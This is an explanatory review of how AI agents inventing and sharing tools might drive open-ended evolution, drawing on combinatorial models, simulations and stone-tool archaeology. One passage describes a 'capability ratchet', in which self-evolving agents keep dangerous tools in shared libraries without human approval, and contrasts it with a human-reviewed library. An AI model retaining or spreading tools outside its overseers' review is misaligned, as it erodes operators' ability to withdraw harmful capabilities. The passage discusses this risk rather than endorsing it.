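# Tool invention by AI agents, and the passing of tools between them, as a driver of open-endedness

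## What an invented tool is, and what open-endedness means

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things. Biological evolution and human technology are both open-ended, but most artificial systems pursue a fixed goal and stop changing once they reach it. Some researchers think that AI agents (programs that observe their surroundings and act on them to carry out tasks) could be open-ended if they invented tools, left them where other agents could find them, and reworked the tools they found.

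The idea of agents inventing tools and passing them on appeared in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022), which asked how an agent should interface with a task space that never stops growing. Its running example is a virtual assistant that chats with a user and runs errands on the web, such as hailing a cab or buying a product. New websites and new kinds of errand keep appearing, so no fixed list of actions and input formats will cover them all. Jiang and colleagues suggested that the agent could invent its own tools, either hardware or programs, to deal with them. It might then pass these tools to other agents, "which may further evolve the tool for new purposes". They listed this as one of eight open questions. Their suggestion rests on a broader claim made a few months earlier in *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain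 and colleagues, 2022), that what makes a process open-ended may be inventions that keep working without their inventors.

### Tools, interfaces and artifacts

A tool is something an agent uses to act on its world or to observe it. Nearly all the tools discussed here are programs, because most of the agents are built around language models, which read and write text. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) defines a language model's tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model. The model uses the tool by writing a call to the function with its inputs. The program must be a function, meaning that it applies to other things and returns a result, so an arbitrary snippet of code does not qualify. The survey also cites a definition of animal tool use by Shumaker and colleagues (2011), in which an animal uses an object to alter the form, position or condition of another. Some programs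 do not quite fit this older definition, since a function that looks up a price helps the agent observe its world but alters nothing.

For "interface" there is an exact definition, which Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, wrote for agents that operate computers. An interface is a triple

I = ⟨c, A, O⟩

where c is the part of the computer that the interface connects to, A is a language of requests, and O is a language of observations. If the computer is in state s and the agent makes request a, the computer moves to a new state s′ and returns an observation o, with probabilities that depend on s, a and the interface. A graphical interface accepts clicks and keystrokes and returns screenshots. A shell accepts typed commands and returns text.

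Suppose an agent has to raise 400 prices in a spreadsheet by five per cent. If it works through the screen, then for each price it finds the cell, clicks, types the new number, and checks the next screenshot to see whether the number is in the right cell, scrolling down when it runs out of visible rows. That takes well over a thousand requests, any of which can go wrong. With a bulk-edit function, the agent makes one request, naming the column and the change, and gets back a list of the new values. The file and the final state are the same in both cases. Only A and O differ, and they change the number of requests and the reliability of the job.

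A program like the bulk-edit function comes with its own requests and observations, so an agent that writes one has extended its interface. But Agashe and colleagues point out that a skill composed from preset clicks can only reorder what the interface already allows, so replaying a recording of a thousand clicks still takes a thousand clicks. Even the agent with the bulk-edit function could write it only because people had already given the agent the ability to run code.

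An artifact is any lasting object that an agent leaves in a shared world, such as a program or a written note. In the simulation in *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents live on a grid, where they gather energy, reproduce and die, and they leave behind text artifacts that later agents can read and modify. A lineage is a chain of artifacts in which each one reuses or changes an earlier one. Tools and artifacts only partly overlap. The agents in Agashe and colleagues' experiments write temporary programs that disappear when the task ends, so these programs are tools but not artifacts. A dead agent's farewell note would be an artifact, but it would become a tool only if another agent found a use for it.

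### Using a tool, discovering one and inventing one

"Invention" can mean achievements of very different difficulty. *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (Collis, Kinghorn and Buckley, 2023) distinguishes tool use, tool discovery and tool innovation. Tool use is controlling an external object to change something else. In tool discovery, an agent stumbles on something that works while exploring, then repeats it in the same situation. In tool innovation, the agent works out from the problem what sort of tool would solve it, and makes that tool. An observer who sees only the finished object cannot tell discovery from innovation, so the distinction is hard to apply to animals and infants.

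Collis and colleagues built a toy world that shows the difference. A simulated agent can move between two rooms. The left room holds a vertical tool, V, and the right room holds a horizontal one, H. A reward lies in one of the surrounding rooms, which the agent can reach into but not enter. It needs V to reach into the rooms to the north, H for those to the east and west, and both for the two corner rooms. The agent gets the compound tool HV by picking up one tool while holding the other. At each step it compares all 256 possible plans of four actions and favours those it expects to yield either reward or information about how the world works.

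With a complete model of this world, the agent reached every reward in the fewest possible steps, which is plain tool use. The researchers then took away its knowledge of what its actions do. It learned V and H by trial and error, but when the reward moved to the northeast corner, it had to start exploring again and at first needed about five steps on average, when three were enough. It represented HV as a fourth state, unrelated to the tools it knew. In the last experiment, the researchers had the agent describe a tool by two properties, its sideways reach (x-reach) and its upward reach (y-reach). After practice with V and H alone, this agent went for the northeast corner and made HV, which it had never held before, in three steps.

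The result was messier in the northwest corner. The agent wasted time trying the action "drop" in a situation where it had never used it, and took the best route only when it had nothing more to learn from doing so. When the researchers made it ignore information and pursue only reward, it solved the room in the minimum four steps. The agent from the second experiment still failed to do so after the same change, which is good evidence that the two properties, rather than curiosity, made the difference. The weakness is that Collis and colleagues chose these properties by hand, and admit to having played "the role of an intelligent designer". Their agent could reason its way to a new tool once it had the right concepts, but they left open how an agent might arrive at such concepts.

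Innovation in this sense means constructing a tool without a demonstration, so it excludes learning from others. Jiang and colleagues' answer requires both innovation and tool passing, in which one agent uses a tool that another made, whether it received the tool, found it or copied it. An agent may be good at one and poor at the other.

### Weak and strong open-endedness

After HV there is nothing left to invent in the world of the two rooms. Larger worlds take longer to exhaust, and the question is whether any artificial world can be inexhaustible. Lehman and colleagues distinguish weak open-endedness, in which new and interesting discoveries continue for a time and then level off as the possibilities run out, from strong open-endedness, in which they never level off. An observer who returned to a strongly open-ended system after a year, or a million years, would find its products more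 interesting than before. In 2022 Lehman and colleagues judged that everything researchers had built was only weakly open-ended and that no algorithm came close to the strong kind, though nature evidently had. Their examples included Enhanced POET, a program that generates increasingly hard terrain for two-legged robots to cross, and a hide-and-seek game in which agents learned to assemble blocks into a hideout. Both produced surprising results for a while, then slowed down and stopped producing them.

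The word "interesting" matters in these definitions because a random-number generator produces new strings forever, yet nobody would call it open-ended. *TerraLingua* therefore requires a process not only to produce novelty but also to keep its earlier innovations and elaborate on them, so that the range of things it has made keeps widening.

An agent eventually runs out of things to learn in a fixed environment, because it learns from challenges near the edge of its ability. Jiang and colleagues explain that it learns nothing more from a challenge it can already meet, and almost nothing from one far beyond it. Variety only delays this. NetHack, a dungeon game, builds a different dungeon for every player, but Jiang and colleagues count it as static because it draws them all from a set of parameters that its programmers fixed in advance. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*,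 adds that learning ends when an agent has mastered its set of simulated environments, and that random variation over a very large space is a poor remedy, because the larger the space, the smaller the chance of drawing a situation useful for learning. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes progress stalling in the same way for teams of agents that learn to cooperate inside a game.

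Sheer size does not make an environment open-ended either. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu, 2026) calls an environment open-ended, roughly, if an agent can keep improving only by continually acquiring useful information. It proves that classical "bandit" problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an option and collects a payoff, do not meet this definition, even with infinitely many options and no upper limit on the payoffs. These problems seem to lack an environment that itself keeps changing. Lehman and colleagues proposed that agents could change the environment by filling it with inventions, which the researchers call "detached conditional things".

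### Language-model agents and tool libraries

This was mostly a hope when Lehman and colleagues wrote, but researchers can now try it with agents built on language models. Such an agent runs in a loop in which the model receives a prompt and proposes an action, ordinary software carries out the action, and the result goes into the next prompt. The software around the model is called the harness, though *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the word has no single agreed definition. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines it broadly, to include whatever decides what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it stores its state and when it must stop. Agashe and colleagues use a narrower definition that suits invented tools better, in which the harness runs the agent's requests and enforces permissions and budgets, while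 the interface determines which operations exist and what they return. Under this definition, an agent can write itself a spreadsheet function and still depend on the harness for permission to open the file.

Many of these agents keep the tools they make in a tool library, a stored collection that agents can search, reuse and revise. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists four operations that develop a library: creating, selecting, refining and reusing tools. Some systems are designed for reuse from the start. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that breaks each new program into small units, because a small unit is more likely to fit a later task than a long program written for one job.

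A library of this kind is already in use in an Amazon fulfilment centre. In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one language model write 44 tools, one for each check in a written procedure for diagnosing alarms on the loading dock. Two other models use the same library unchanged. This is a modest form of tool passing, since the receiving models call the tools but do not develop them further.

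### Where researchers disagree

Researchers disagree about what drives open-endedness. Lehman and colleagues emphasize inventions that agents leave in the world. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, find that open-ended growth is extremely rare in a computer model of whole societies. In the model, it occurs only when a society's technology evolves together with its "search space", their term for the needs, problems and goals the technology has to meet. If they are right, the stock of tools will stop growing unless new needs, problems or goals also arise.

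A second disagreement is whether today's agents show open-endedness at all. *TerraLingua* reports branching lineages of artifacts, which is consistent with a culture that builds on itself. But *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) followed 15 long runs of interacting models and found that the content soon narrowed, even though the wording stayed varied. Human discussions of the same topics on Reddit kept more variety. The study measured the meaning of the models' messages, not the tools they made, so it is only indirect evidence against *TerraLingua*.

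Lin and colleagues warn of a safety risk, the "capability ratchet", in which a dangerous tool that has entered a library and proved useful persists through every later generation of agents. Kujanpää and colleagues describe a library at Amazon that gives tools version numbers, logs every call, and lets operators withdraw a faulty tool by changing a setting. The two accounts differ largely because of who decides which tools stay. Lin and colleagues consider agents that choose for themselves what to keep, with no human approval at each step, whereas at Amazon a person reviews a corrected tool before it goes into service.

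## The view that inventions left in the world keep evolution going

By 2022 some researchers thought that the environment limits how long a system can keep producing new things. Some wanted to put agents into more complex environments, such as video games, and others wanted the environment to evolve along with the agents. Lehman and colleagues pointed out that nobody had a theory of what kind of added complexity would make novelty last. They proposed one in a short passage of a long paper about using language models to evolve programs, and called it only "a possible theory".

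### Detached conditional things

Lehman and colleagues observe that every artificial system so far has levelled off. They suspect that the environments are the cause, because they offer only a finite range of experiences. Once the agents have exhausted these, even the best algorithm can discover nothing new. An endless process therefore needs an environment that can change forever.

Intelligent animals have caused much of the change in Earth's environment since they first appeared. Humans learned to leave behind objects, such as houses, vehicles and programs, that alter what they and everyone else can do. Each object creates an opportunity to invent others. For example, the door gave people a reason to invent the key, and the key gave them a reason to invent the lock pick. Lehman and colleagues conclude that artificial agents must likewise be able to leave inventions in their world in response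 to the inventions already there. They call these inventions "detached conditional things", or DCTs.

"Detached" means the thing exists apart from its maker, so others can use it and it can outlast its maker. Stronger claws are also an improvement, but they are part of one animal's body, and only its descendants can inherit them. "Conditional" means the maker produces the thing in response to what it observes. A machine that scattered random objects over a landscape would leave detached things and would never stop changing the landscape, but none of its objects would depend on the earlier ones. The chain from door to lock pick needs both properties, because a stranger has to be able to find the door and then make something that fits it.

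Lehman and colleagues add that DCTs speed up open-endedness because they change the environment within a single lifetime. Genetic evolution responds to a change only over generations, as a useful mutation arises by chance, helps its carrier reproduce, and spreads through the carrier's descendants. If a generation lasts 25 years, there are only forty generations in a thousand years. But someone who sees a door can make a key within days, the neighbours can copy it, and the next inventor starts in a world that already has keys.

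In the last step of the argument, Lehman and colleagues propose that agents describe their inventions as programs. Earlier systems with evolving environments used a format made for one part of the world, such as the walls of a maze or the height of the ground. A maze format may be able to express every possible maze, but it can't express a door. A program can spell out how to assemble any artifact, as programs already do for chip layouts and 3-D printing, and it can also be the invention itself. Agents that search through possible programs, and write new ones to suit what they find around them, might therefore supply a world of unlimited capacity.

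Some of these steps have better support than others. Humans have certainly changed their world by leaving inventions in it, and the artificial systems did level off. Lehman and colleagues infer that the systems levelled off because their worlds were finite, but they introduce this explanation with an "if". Agents too weak to make further discoveries would also level off in a world that still held plenty. The claim about programs is correct about what programs can describe, but an agent might never find the interesting programs among the astronomical number of useless ones. The paper did not test the theory, because its main experiment, in which models designed walking robots, never released the robots into a world where other agents could build on them. *TerraLingua* comes closer to a test, since its artifacts last and its agents are instructed by default that they have no set goal.

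### New sensors and effectors

Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, observes that much work on digital organisms has looked only at how well they process information. For example, in Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and compete, the organisms evolved the ability to compute logic functions. But some of the most remarkable steps in biological evolution gave organisms new sensors and effectors, meaning new ways of perceiving the environment and acting on it. The first animals with eyes could use information that they could not have got from smell and touch, however well they processed it.

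Inventions can do the same for agents. A thermometer is a sensor that its owner did not have to evolve, and a vehicle is an effector. This is a strong point in favour of the theory of DCTs because it explains why an invention can open up possibilities that better reasoning alone would not.

However, a new sensor is useful only if the world contains something for it to detect. Taylor notes that the physical and chemical world offers organisms an enormous supply of phenomena to exploit, whereas the designer of an artificial world has to put them there. Taylor leaves open how sensors and effectors could evolve without being "programmed in". The need for phenomena to exploit also limits what follows from the universality of programs. An agent in a simulated world could write a flawless description of a thermometer, but the description is useless if that world has no temperature. An agent that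 works on the real web or controls laboratory equipment has far more phenomena to exploit, but only those it can access through its interface.

Taylor lists five requirements for open-ended evolution, including a rich medium and a continuing drive. Without the drive, a system may stop exploring even though it has plenty of room. In nature, the drive comes largely from other organisms, whose evolution keeps changing the conditions everyone lives under. Some organisms do this indirectly, by altering the shared surroundings, and DCTs would act in the same way. Taylor warns that a drive of this sort may produce endless change without any increase in complexity.

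Shared worlds also pose a practical difficulty. In Core War, an early game in which programs fought over a computer's memory, any program could overwrite any other. The later system Tierra prevented this, and Taylor credits the protection with making prolonged evolution possible, but it also left the programs relatively isolated. Designers of a world of DCTs would face a similar choice, because useful artifacts may not survive for long if any agent can alter them, but later agents have less to work with if no agent can.

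### Circuits built from earlier circuits

The idea that each invention makes others possible is older than the theory of DCTs. Arthur and Polak had already simulated a version of it in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004), and the work also appeared as a journal article in 2006. Their inventions were logic circuits, which turn binary inputs into binary outputs. They chose circuits because it is easy to check what a circuit does. By contrast, Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution*, it would be hard to work out by computer whether combining papermaking with the Haber process (a way of making ammonia) would do anything useful.

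Most runs began with a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. Arthur and Polak also gave the simulation a list of needs, such as negation, comparing two numbers, and adding numbers of up to eight binary digits (bits). At each step the simulation picked between two and twelve existing components, wired them together at random and compared the result with the list. If the new circuit came closer to meeting a need than any earlier one, or did the same job with fewer parts, the simulation kept it and packaged it as a component for later circuits. The new circuit also replaced the one it had improved on wherever that one was used.

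Within 250,000 steps, some runs produced a circuit that adds two four-bit numbers. When Arthur and Polak cut the list of needs down to those that help with addition, a circuit that adds eight-bit numbers appeared within 64,000 steps. Chance alone cannot explain the eight-bit circuit, because a circuit with that many inputs and outputs can behave in more than 10^177,554 ways, and only one is correct addition.

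The simulation succeeded because it kept intermediate circuits, such as the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried bit. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the list of needs, a million steps did not produce even an adder for two-bit numbers. Keeping partial successes also helped. The simulation kept one circuit, TECH-712, because it got two of the three output bits of two-bit addition right, and a later circuit corrected the remaining bit.

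This supports the claim that inventions make further inventions possible, but the conditions were helpful because the needs on the list build on one another, as four-bit addition builds on smaller additions. When Arthur and Polak asked for arbitrary patterns of outputs instead, the simulation often failed to find them. The list was finite, so once the simulation had met every need, it could only find ways to meet them with fewer components. Because every circuit was built from NAND gates, none acquired a new sensor or effector in Taylor's sense. In *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), Arthur describes real technology as growing both by recombining existing building blocks and by capturing newly discovered phenomena, but the simulation includes only recombination.

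It also leaves out the way one invention can create a need for another, which the example of the door and the key depends on. In the simulation, an old circuit helps a new one by becoming part of it. The door helped bring about the key by creating a need for it, though a key contains no part of a door. Arthur and Polak recognise that technologies create needs, and say that ideally the needs would come from agents living in the artificial world, but they wrote the list of needs themselves to keep things simple.

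### The theory of the adjacent possible

A mathematical version of the argument comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who uses "the adjacent possible" for the things that could arise next, given what exists now. A space shuttle was not in the adjacent possible before anyone had developed rockets. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turned this into an equation for the number of kinds of goods in an economy. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, and Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, then worked out how it behaves. The abbreviation stands for "theory of the adjacent possible". With a term for loss, the equation is

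M(t+1) = M(t)(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i)

where M(t) is the number of kinds of tools at step t, μ is the fraction that disappears at each step, and C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i tools out of M. The number αᵢ is the chance that a given set of i tools yields a new one. The sum runs over sets of every size, up to the whole stock. Some versions start it at single tools, which stand for modifications of one earlier tool, and others start it at pairs.

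In one simple case, αᵢ equals a^i for some small number a, so that larger sets are less and less likely to work. If the sum starts at single tools and nothing disappears, the equation becomes

M(t+1) = M(t) + (1 + a)^M(t) − 1

Suppose that a is 0.1 and that there are ten tools at the start. Each tool has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a modified version, which gives one new tool on average. Each of the 45 pairs has a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a new tool, which adds 0.45. The 120 sets of three add 0.12, and larger sets add a little more, for a total of about 1.6 new tools in the first step. The stock then grows as follows.

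| Step | Tools in stock | New tools in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 25.7 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 36.3 | 30.8 |
| 7 | 67.1 | 599 |
| 8 | 666 | about 4 × 10^27 |

With a fixed at 0.1, each additional tool multiplies the term (1 + a)^M by 1.1, so the rate of invention roughly doubles with every seven tools. At first it takes more than three steps to gain seven tools, and growth looks unremarkable. But under the same rule, step 7 alone brings 31 new tools, which multiplies the rate almost twentyfold, and the next step brings about 600.

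The length of the slow phase depends heavily on *a*. In a version studied by Steel and colleagues, where inventions arrive at random moments, the explosion comes after about 242 steps on average with ten starting items and *a* set to 0.01. Koppl and colleagues use this pattern to explain the Industrial Revolution. In their view, people have always tinkered with what they had, and a takeoff was bound to happen eventually, without any special cause in the culture or institutions of eighteenth-century England.

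Cortês and colleagues examined a variant in which modifying a single item is far easier than combining several. In the slow phase, the stock of items grows almost exactly exponentially for about 200 steps, and then it suddenly explodes. They conclude that nobody could predict the timing of such an explosion before it had begun.

Cortês and colleagues point out that the equation also overcounts, because it lets the same parts produce the same item again at every step. They corrected for this in the extreme case where every combination works. Starting from two items and combining at least two at a time, the number of items grows as 2, 3, 7, 127 and then about 10^38 without the correction. With it, the sequence is 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10^17, which is still explosive growth. They found no simple way to make the correction when only some combinations work.

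When Steel and colleagues allowed no more than four items per combination in their simulations, the stock still exploded, after about 250 steps instead of 242. This matters because about three quarters of the 599 new tools that turn 67 into 666 in the worked example come from sets of five or more, and probably few inventors combine that many things at once.

### What loss changes

Tools also disappear, as carriages and harness shops did after the invention of the car. In the worked example, ten tools produce 1.59 new ones in the first step, so the stock shrinks if more than about 16 per cent of it is lost per step. At 17 per cent it falls to nothing, because a smaller stock offers fewer combinations and invention slows further. At 15 per cent it grows so slowly that after eight steps it stands at 11 instead of 666. It still explodes eventually. Cortês and colleagues found that the loss rate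 makes little difference in the end unless it is extremely close to the critical value.

When chance plays a part, the stock can either explode or die out from the same starting point. Steel and colleagues ran their simulation ten times with a loss rate of one per cent, and the stock exploded in seven runs and died out in three. Once it had reached about 100 items, it soon exploded. They also proved that every run must end in one of these two ways.

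That proof makes the equation hard to apply to artificial systems, because those that Lehman and colleagues discussed levelled off, which the basic equation does not allow. Something the equation leaves out must restrain growth in those systems. Cortês and colleagues suggest one possibility for future work, which is to add a term for the limited number of inventors available to create and test things. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) mentions related work in which ageing effects prevent the explosion in some cases.

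The loss term is also crude because it removes every item at the same rate, independently of the others, but Arthur and Polak's circuits disappeared in groups. A better circuit could make an old one useless, and the old one's parts then lost their use too. These collapses varied in size, and they sometimes reduced the number of circuits in use even as technology improved.

Another kind of loss occurs when an object survives but nobody knows how to make more. Koppl and colleagues retell a story from Petronius's *Satyricon* in which a craftsman shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. The emperor confirms that the man has told nobody how he made it, then has him killed. The cup is detached from its maker, but the method is lost. Programs are safer in this respect, since anyone who has the code can copy it.

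### One history or a law

The main evidence for the equation is the history of human tools. Steel and colleagues write that there were perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool some 2.6 million years ago, and that the number of kinds of tool grew to several hundred by the time of the Cro-Magnons, thousands in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago, and billions today. They say this fits the equation "at least qualitatively". That qualified wording is fair, because the early numbers are rough guesses and any curve that stays low and then rises sharply would fit them as well.

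The slow phase may have begun even earlier. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that deliberate flaking of stone started about 3.9 million years ago. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the dated African sites long enough to suggest that the knowledge was lost along the way. So for a very long time our ancestors left durable tools where others could pick them up. If inventions left in the world were enough to keep invention going, these tools should have become steadily more elaborate.

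Stone tools hardly grew more complex for most of the past 3.3 million years. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured complexity by the number of steps it takes to make a tool. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), tools took one to six steps until about 1.8 million years ago and four to seven until about 600,000 years ago. The range then rose quickly to between five and eighteen. Paige and Perreault attribute the rise to cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it learned from the last.

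The equation could explain a long slow phase, but only if the process was the same before and after the rise, and Paige and Perreault think that it changed. This is a problem for Steel and colleagues, who treat the whole 2.6 million years as a single process. It matters less for Koppl and colleagues, whose account starts after the change, with composite tools about 300,000 years ago. Either way, the stone tools are evidence against the idea that detached objects are sufficient on their own.

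The economic evidence is weaker than it may look. Koppl and colleagues' model matched estimates of world output from AD 1 to 2015 reasonably well, but they chose its settings to produce that match and took population growth from the historical record instead of deriving it. Steel and colleagues concede that an ordinary model could give a similar curve if outside events, such as mass production and better transport, raised the rate of invention over a century or two.

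*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) goes further, arguing that the equation roughly describes not only the growing complexity of tools but also that of molecules over the history of the universe and of living species over four billion years. If one equation governed all three, human history would be one instance of a general pattern, and a world of artificial inventors might follow the same course. But the fit is again only rough, and human technology is a single case, because societies have traded with and copied one another for so long that their takeoffs are not independent.

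Koppl and colleagues give a good example of how a curve of this shape can fail. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated, with some irony about the precision, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fitted past growth well but included nothing that would slow it, and population growth has been slowing since about 1970.

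There is better evidence for the more modest claim that people invent by combining things. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, which found that the share of American patents resting on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the nineteenth century to more than three quarters in recent decades. This does not establish that technology becomes more complex over time. *Complexity and technological evolution* examines two sources that researchers often cite for that idea, a count of outstanding contributions in eleven academic fields and a history of inventions such as the steam engine and the transistor. The count shows that contributions became more numerous and the history shows that inventions grew out of earlier ones, but neither measures complexity.

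### Useful and useless combinations

When the economist Paul Romer presented calculations of this kind at a seminar, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Koppl and colleagues deal with the problem by definition, counting only goods that increase value, and they assume that a fixed proportion of combinations will do so. But the fixed proportion is the point in dispute. If good combinations became rarer as fast as the total number of combinations grew, there would be no explosion. The equation also gives a combination that has failed a hundred times the same chance at the next attempt, so even a bad combination will eventually succeed if people keep trying it.

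In Jones's more careful treatment, each recipe has its own productivity, drawn at random, and people use only the best recipe they have found. With N ingredients, each of which a recipe may include or leave out, there are 2^N recipes. Suppose that productivity has an exponential upper tail, so that each further unit is harder to reach by the same factor. The best of K recipes then improves in proportion to the logarithm of K. Since the logarithm of 2^N is proportional to N, the best recipe improves only in proportion to the number of ingredients. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of recipes from about a million to about a trillion, but only roughly doubles the productivity of the best one.

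In this model, explosive growth in the number of possible inventions produces only steady improvement. The result depends on how rare good recipes are and on people evaluating all the recipes. But Jones recalls the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that growth is limited by our ability to process ideas, because there will always be more combinations than anyone can try. Agents with a large tool library would face the same limit if they had to test combinations one by one.

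An inventor who can predict what is likely to work may need to do less testing. People who know that chicken goes badly with ice cream will not try it with sorbet, but Jones excludes this kind of inference by assuming that one recipe's productivity is unrelated to another's. Lehman and colleagues tested whether language models have some of this judgement. They took a short program that adds four bits and reports whether the sum is odd, put up to five errors into it, and looked for a single change that would fix them all. Random mutation never corrected all five errors in 100,000 attempts, but a small language model trained on programmers' code changes sometimes did. That is a large advantage over blind recombination, though repairing a familiar program is much easier than recognising the value of something nobody has made before.

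In all of these models, inventions cannot change the standard by which they are judged. Arthur and Polak use a list of needs, Koppl and colleagues use a fixed chance that an invention increases value, and Jones uses a productivity that each recipe has from the start. In the example of the door and the key, the standard does change, because a key has no use until there are doors. Lehman and colleagues rely on such changes to keep the process going, but they do not show that new inventions will create new needs fast enough to do so.

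## The view that tools need growing needs, resources and rivals

Making a tool takes time and materials, and the maker recovers them only if the tool does something that somebody wants done. The main alternative to the theory of detached conditional things starts from this fact and holds that inventors stop once their tools meet their existing needs, however many inventions are available. For invention to continue, something must keep creating new needs, and inventors must gain enough resources from meeting them to make further attempts, most of which will fail.

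Three earlier cases fit this view. The language model at Amazon stopped at 44 tools because there were only 44 checks. Once Arthur and Polak's simulation had met every need on its list, it could only find ways to meet them with fewer parts. Stone tools hardly grew more complex for most of their history. The old inventions remained available in all three cases, so their loss cannot explain why better ones did not follow.

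### Needs and technology as strings of bits

Winters and Charbonneau turned the idea into a computer model called bitw0r1d. Models in which inventions combine, such as the TAP equation, usually leave needs out, while models in which a society perfects its tools usually keep the needs fixed. In bitw0r1d both can change. One string of ones and zeros, T, represents a society's whole technology. Another, S, represents its search space of needs, problems and goals. No single bit stands for a particular tool or need. The length of a string represents its complexity, and the match between the strings determines how effective the technology is:

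E = 1 − LD(T, S) / max(C_T, C_S)

Here C_T and C_S are the lengths of the two strings. LD is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-bit insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. The society earns resources according to

R = C_S·E − C_T(1 − E)

where C_S·E is the benefit of meeting needs and C_T(1 − E) is the cost of keeping up technology that does not fit them.

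Suppose that T is 1011 and S is 10111. Inserting one bit turns T into S, so E is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, and R is 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 3.2. If the society adds the missing bit to its technology, T matches S and R rises to 5, the maximum while S has five bits. Now suppose that S gains a sixth bit and becomes 101110. E drops to 5/6 and R to about 4.2. The society's R has to fall like this before it can exceed 5, and it reaches 6 when T gains the same bit.

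R also sets the number of changes that the society can try in each generation. Each attempt is equally likely to go to T or to S, and it deletes a bit, flips one or inserts a new one, again with equal chances. The society adopts the change with probability

P(T′) = (1 − η) + η·1[E(T′, S) > E(T, S)]

P(S′) = (1 − λ) + λ·1[E(T, S′) > E(T, S)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the change improves the match and 0 if it does not. A society therefore always adopts an improvement. It adopts other changes only by chance, with probability 1 − η for technology and 1 − λ for needs.

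Once the match is perfect, any new need lowers E, so the sixth bit could enter S only by chance. If λ is 0.8, that happens in one out of five attempts. Either of two changes would then restore the match. T could gain a 0 at its end, which happens in one out of 36 attempts to change T, or S could lose its new bit, which happens in one out of 18 attempts to change S. So the society is twice as likely to drop the new need as to meet it, unless some other chance change comes first.

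A tool can also come before the need for it and then create that need. If T gains the extra bit while S still has five, R falls from 5 to about 3.2, so an idle tool lowers R more than an unmet need does. But adding the same bit to S now improves the match, and the society will adopt that change whenever it comes up.

### How rarely growth takes off

Each simulated society started with two random bits of technology and two of needs. At that size, one wrong bit reduces E to 0.5 and R to zero, whereas one wrong bit in a hundred would leave R at 98. To help societies survive this stage, Winters and Charbonneau gave each one a reserve of 100 units. They ran 1,000 simulations for each pair of values of η and λ, and stopped each run after 10,000 generations, or earlier if a string reached 10,000 bits or the resources and the reserve ran out.

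About 98 per cent of the runs ended because resources ran out. The share of runs that lasted 10,000 generations was highest, at about 11.4 per cent, with η at 0.95 and λ at 0.80. When chance dominated both strings, they drifted apart and every society collapsed. When selection was almost perfect on both sides (η and λ at 0.99), societies survived longest on average, about 3,060 generations, but most stayed tiny, with an average of around eleven bits. Their few tools matched their few needs well, and almost any change made them worse off. A minority grew larger, and one reached 2,979 bits.

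Open-ended growth therefore required some randomness to disturb the match and strong selection to repair it. Growth could then accelerate, because a richer society tries more changes in each generation and so finds more useful additions. Winters and Charbonneau conclude that this happens only when technology and needs evolve together.

Part of that conclusion follows from how the researchers built the model. R can never exceed C_S, so a society with a fixed list of needs has a fixed maximum income, whatever it invents. The simulations do show how hard it is to keep both strings growing, but the difficulty depends on the settings. The 98 per cent is a share of runs across the values of η and λ that the researchers tried, and nobody knows which values describe a real society. They also didn't report any runs without selection on needs. At η = 0.95 and λ = 0.05, where needs changed almost at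 random, an occasional run still took off, though late and slowly.

The model contains a single society, with no trade or war. It has no individual agents, so it cannot show whether passing tools between agents makes any difference. Winters and Charbonneau also chose a linear payoff, in which each additional bit of need is worth one more unit, and they acknowledge that real search spaces of equal complexity may differ in what they yield. If later needs yielded less than earlier ones, growth might well stall instead of accelerating as it does in the model.

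### Four conditions for open-ended evolution

An older proposal also requires new opportunities but does not require competition. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, put forward four conditions that they think any open-ended evolutionary system must meet:

1. An individual must meet some nontrivial minimum criterion before it can reproduce.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion.
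3. Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
4. The way the system represents individuals must not limit their size or complexity.

On Earth, the criterion is to build and maintain a working reproductive apparatus. Trees illustrate the second condition because they created a way of life that giraffes later took up. Stanley later co-authored the paper on detached conditional things, and the door and the key follow the same pattern as the tree and the giraffe.

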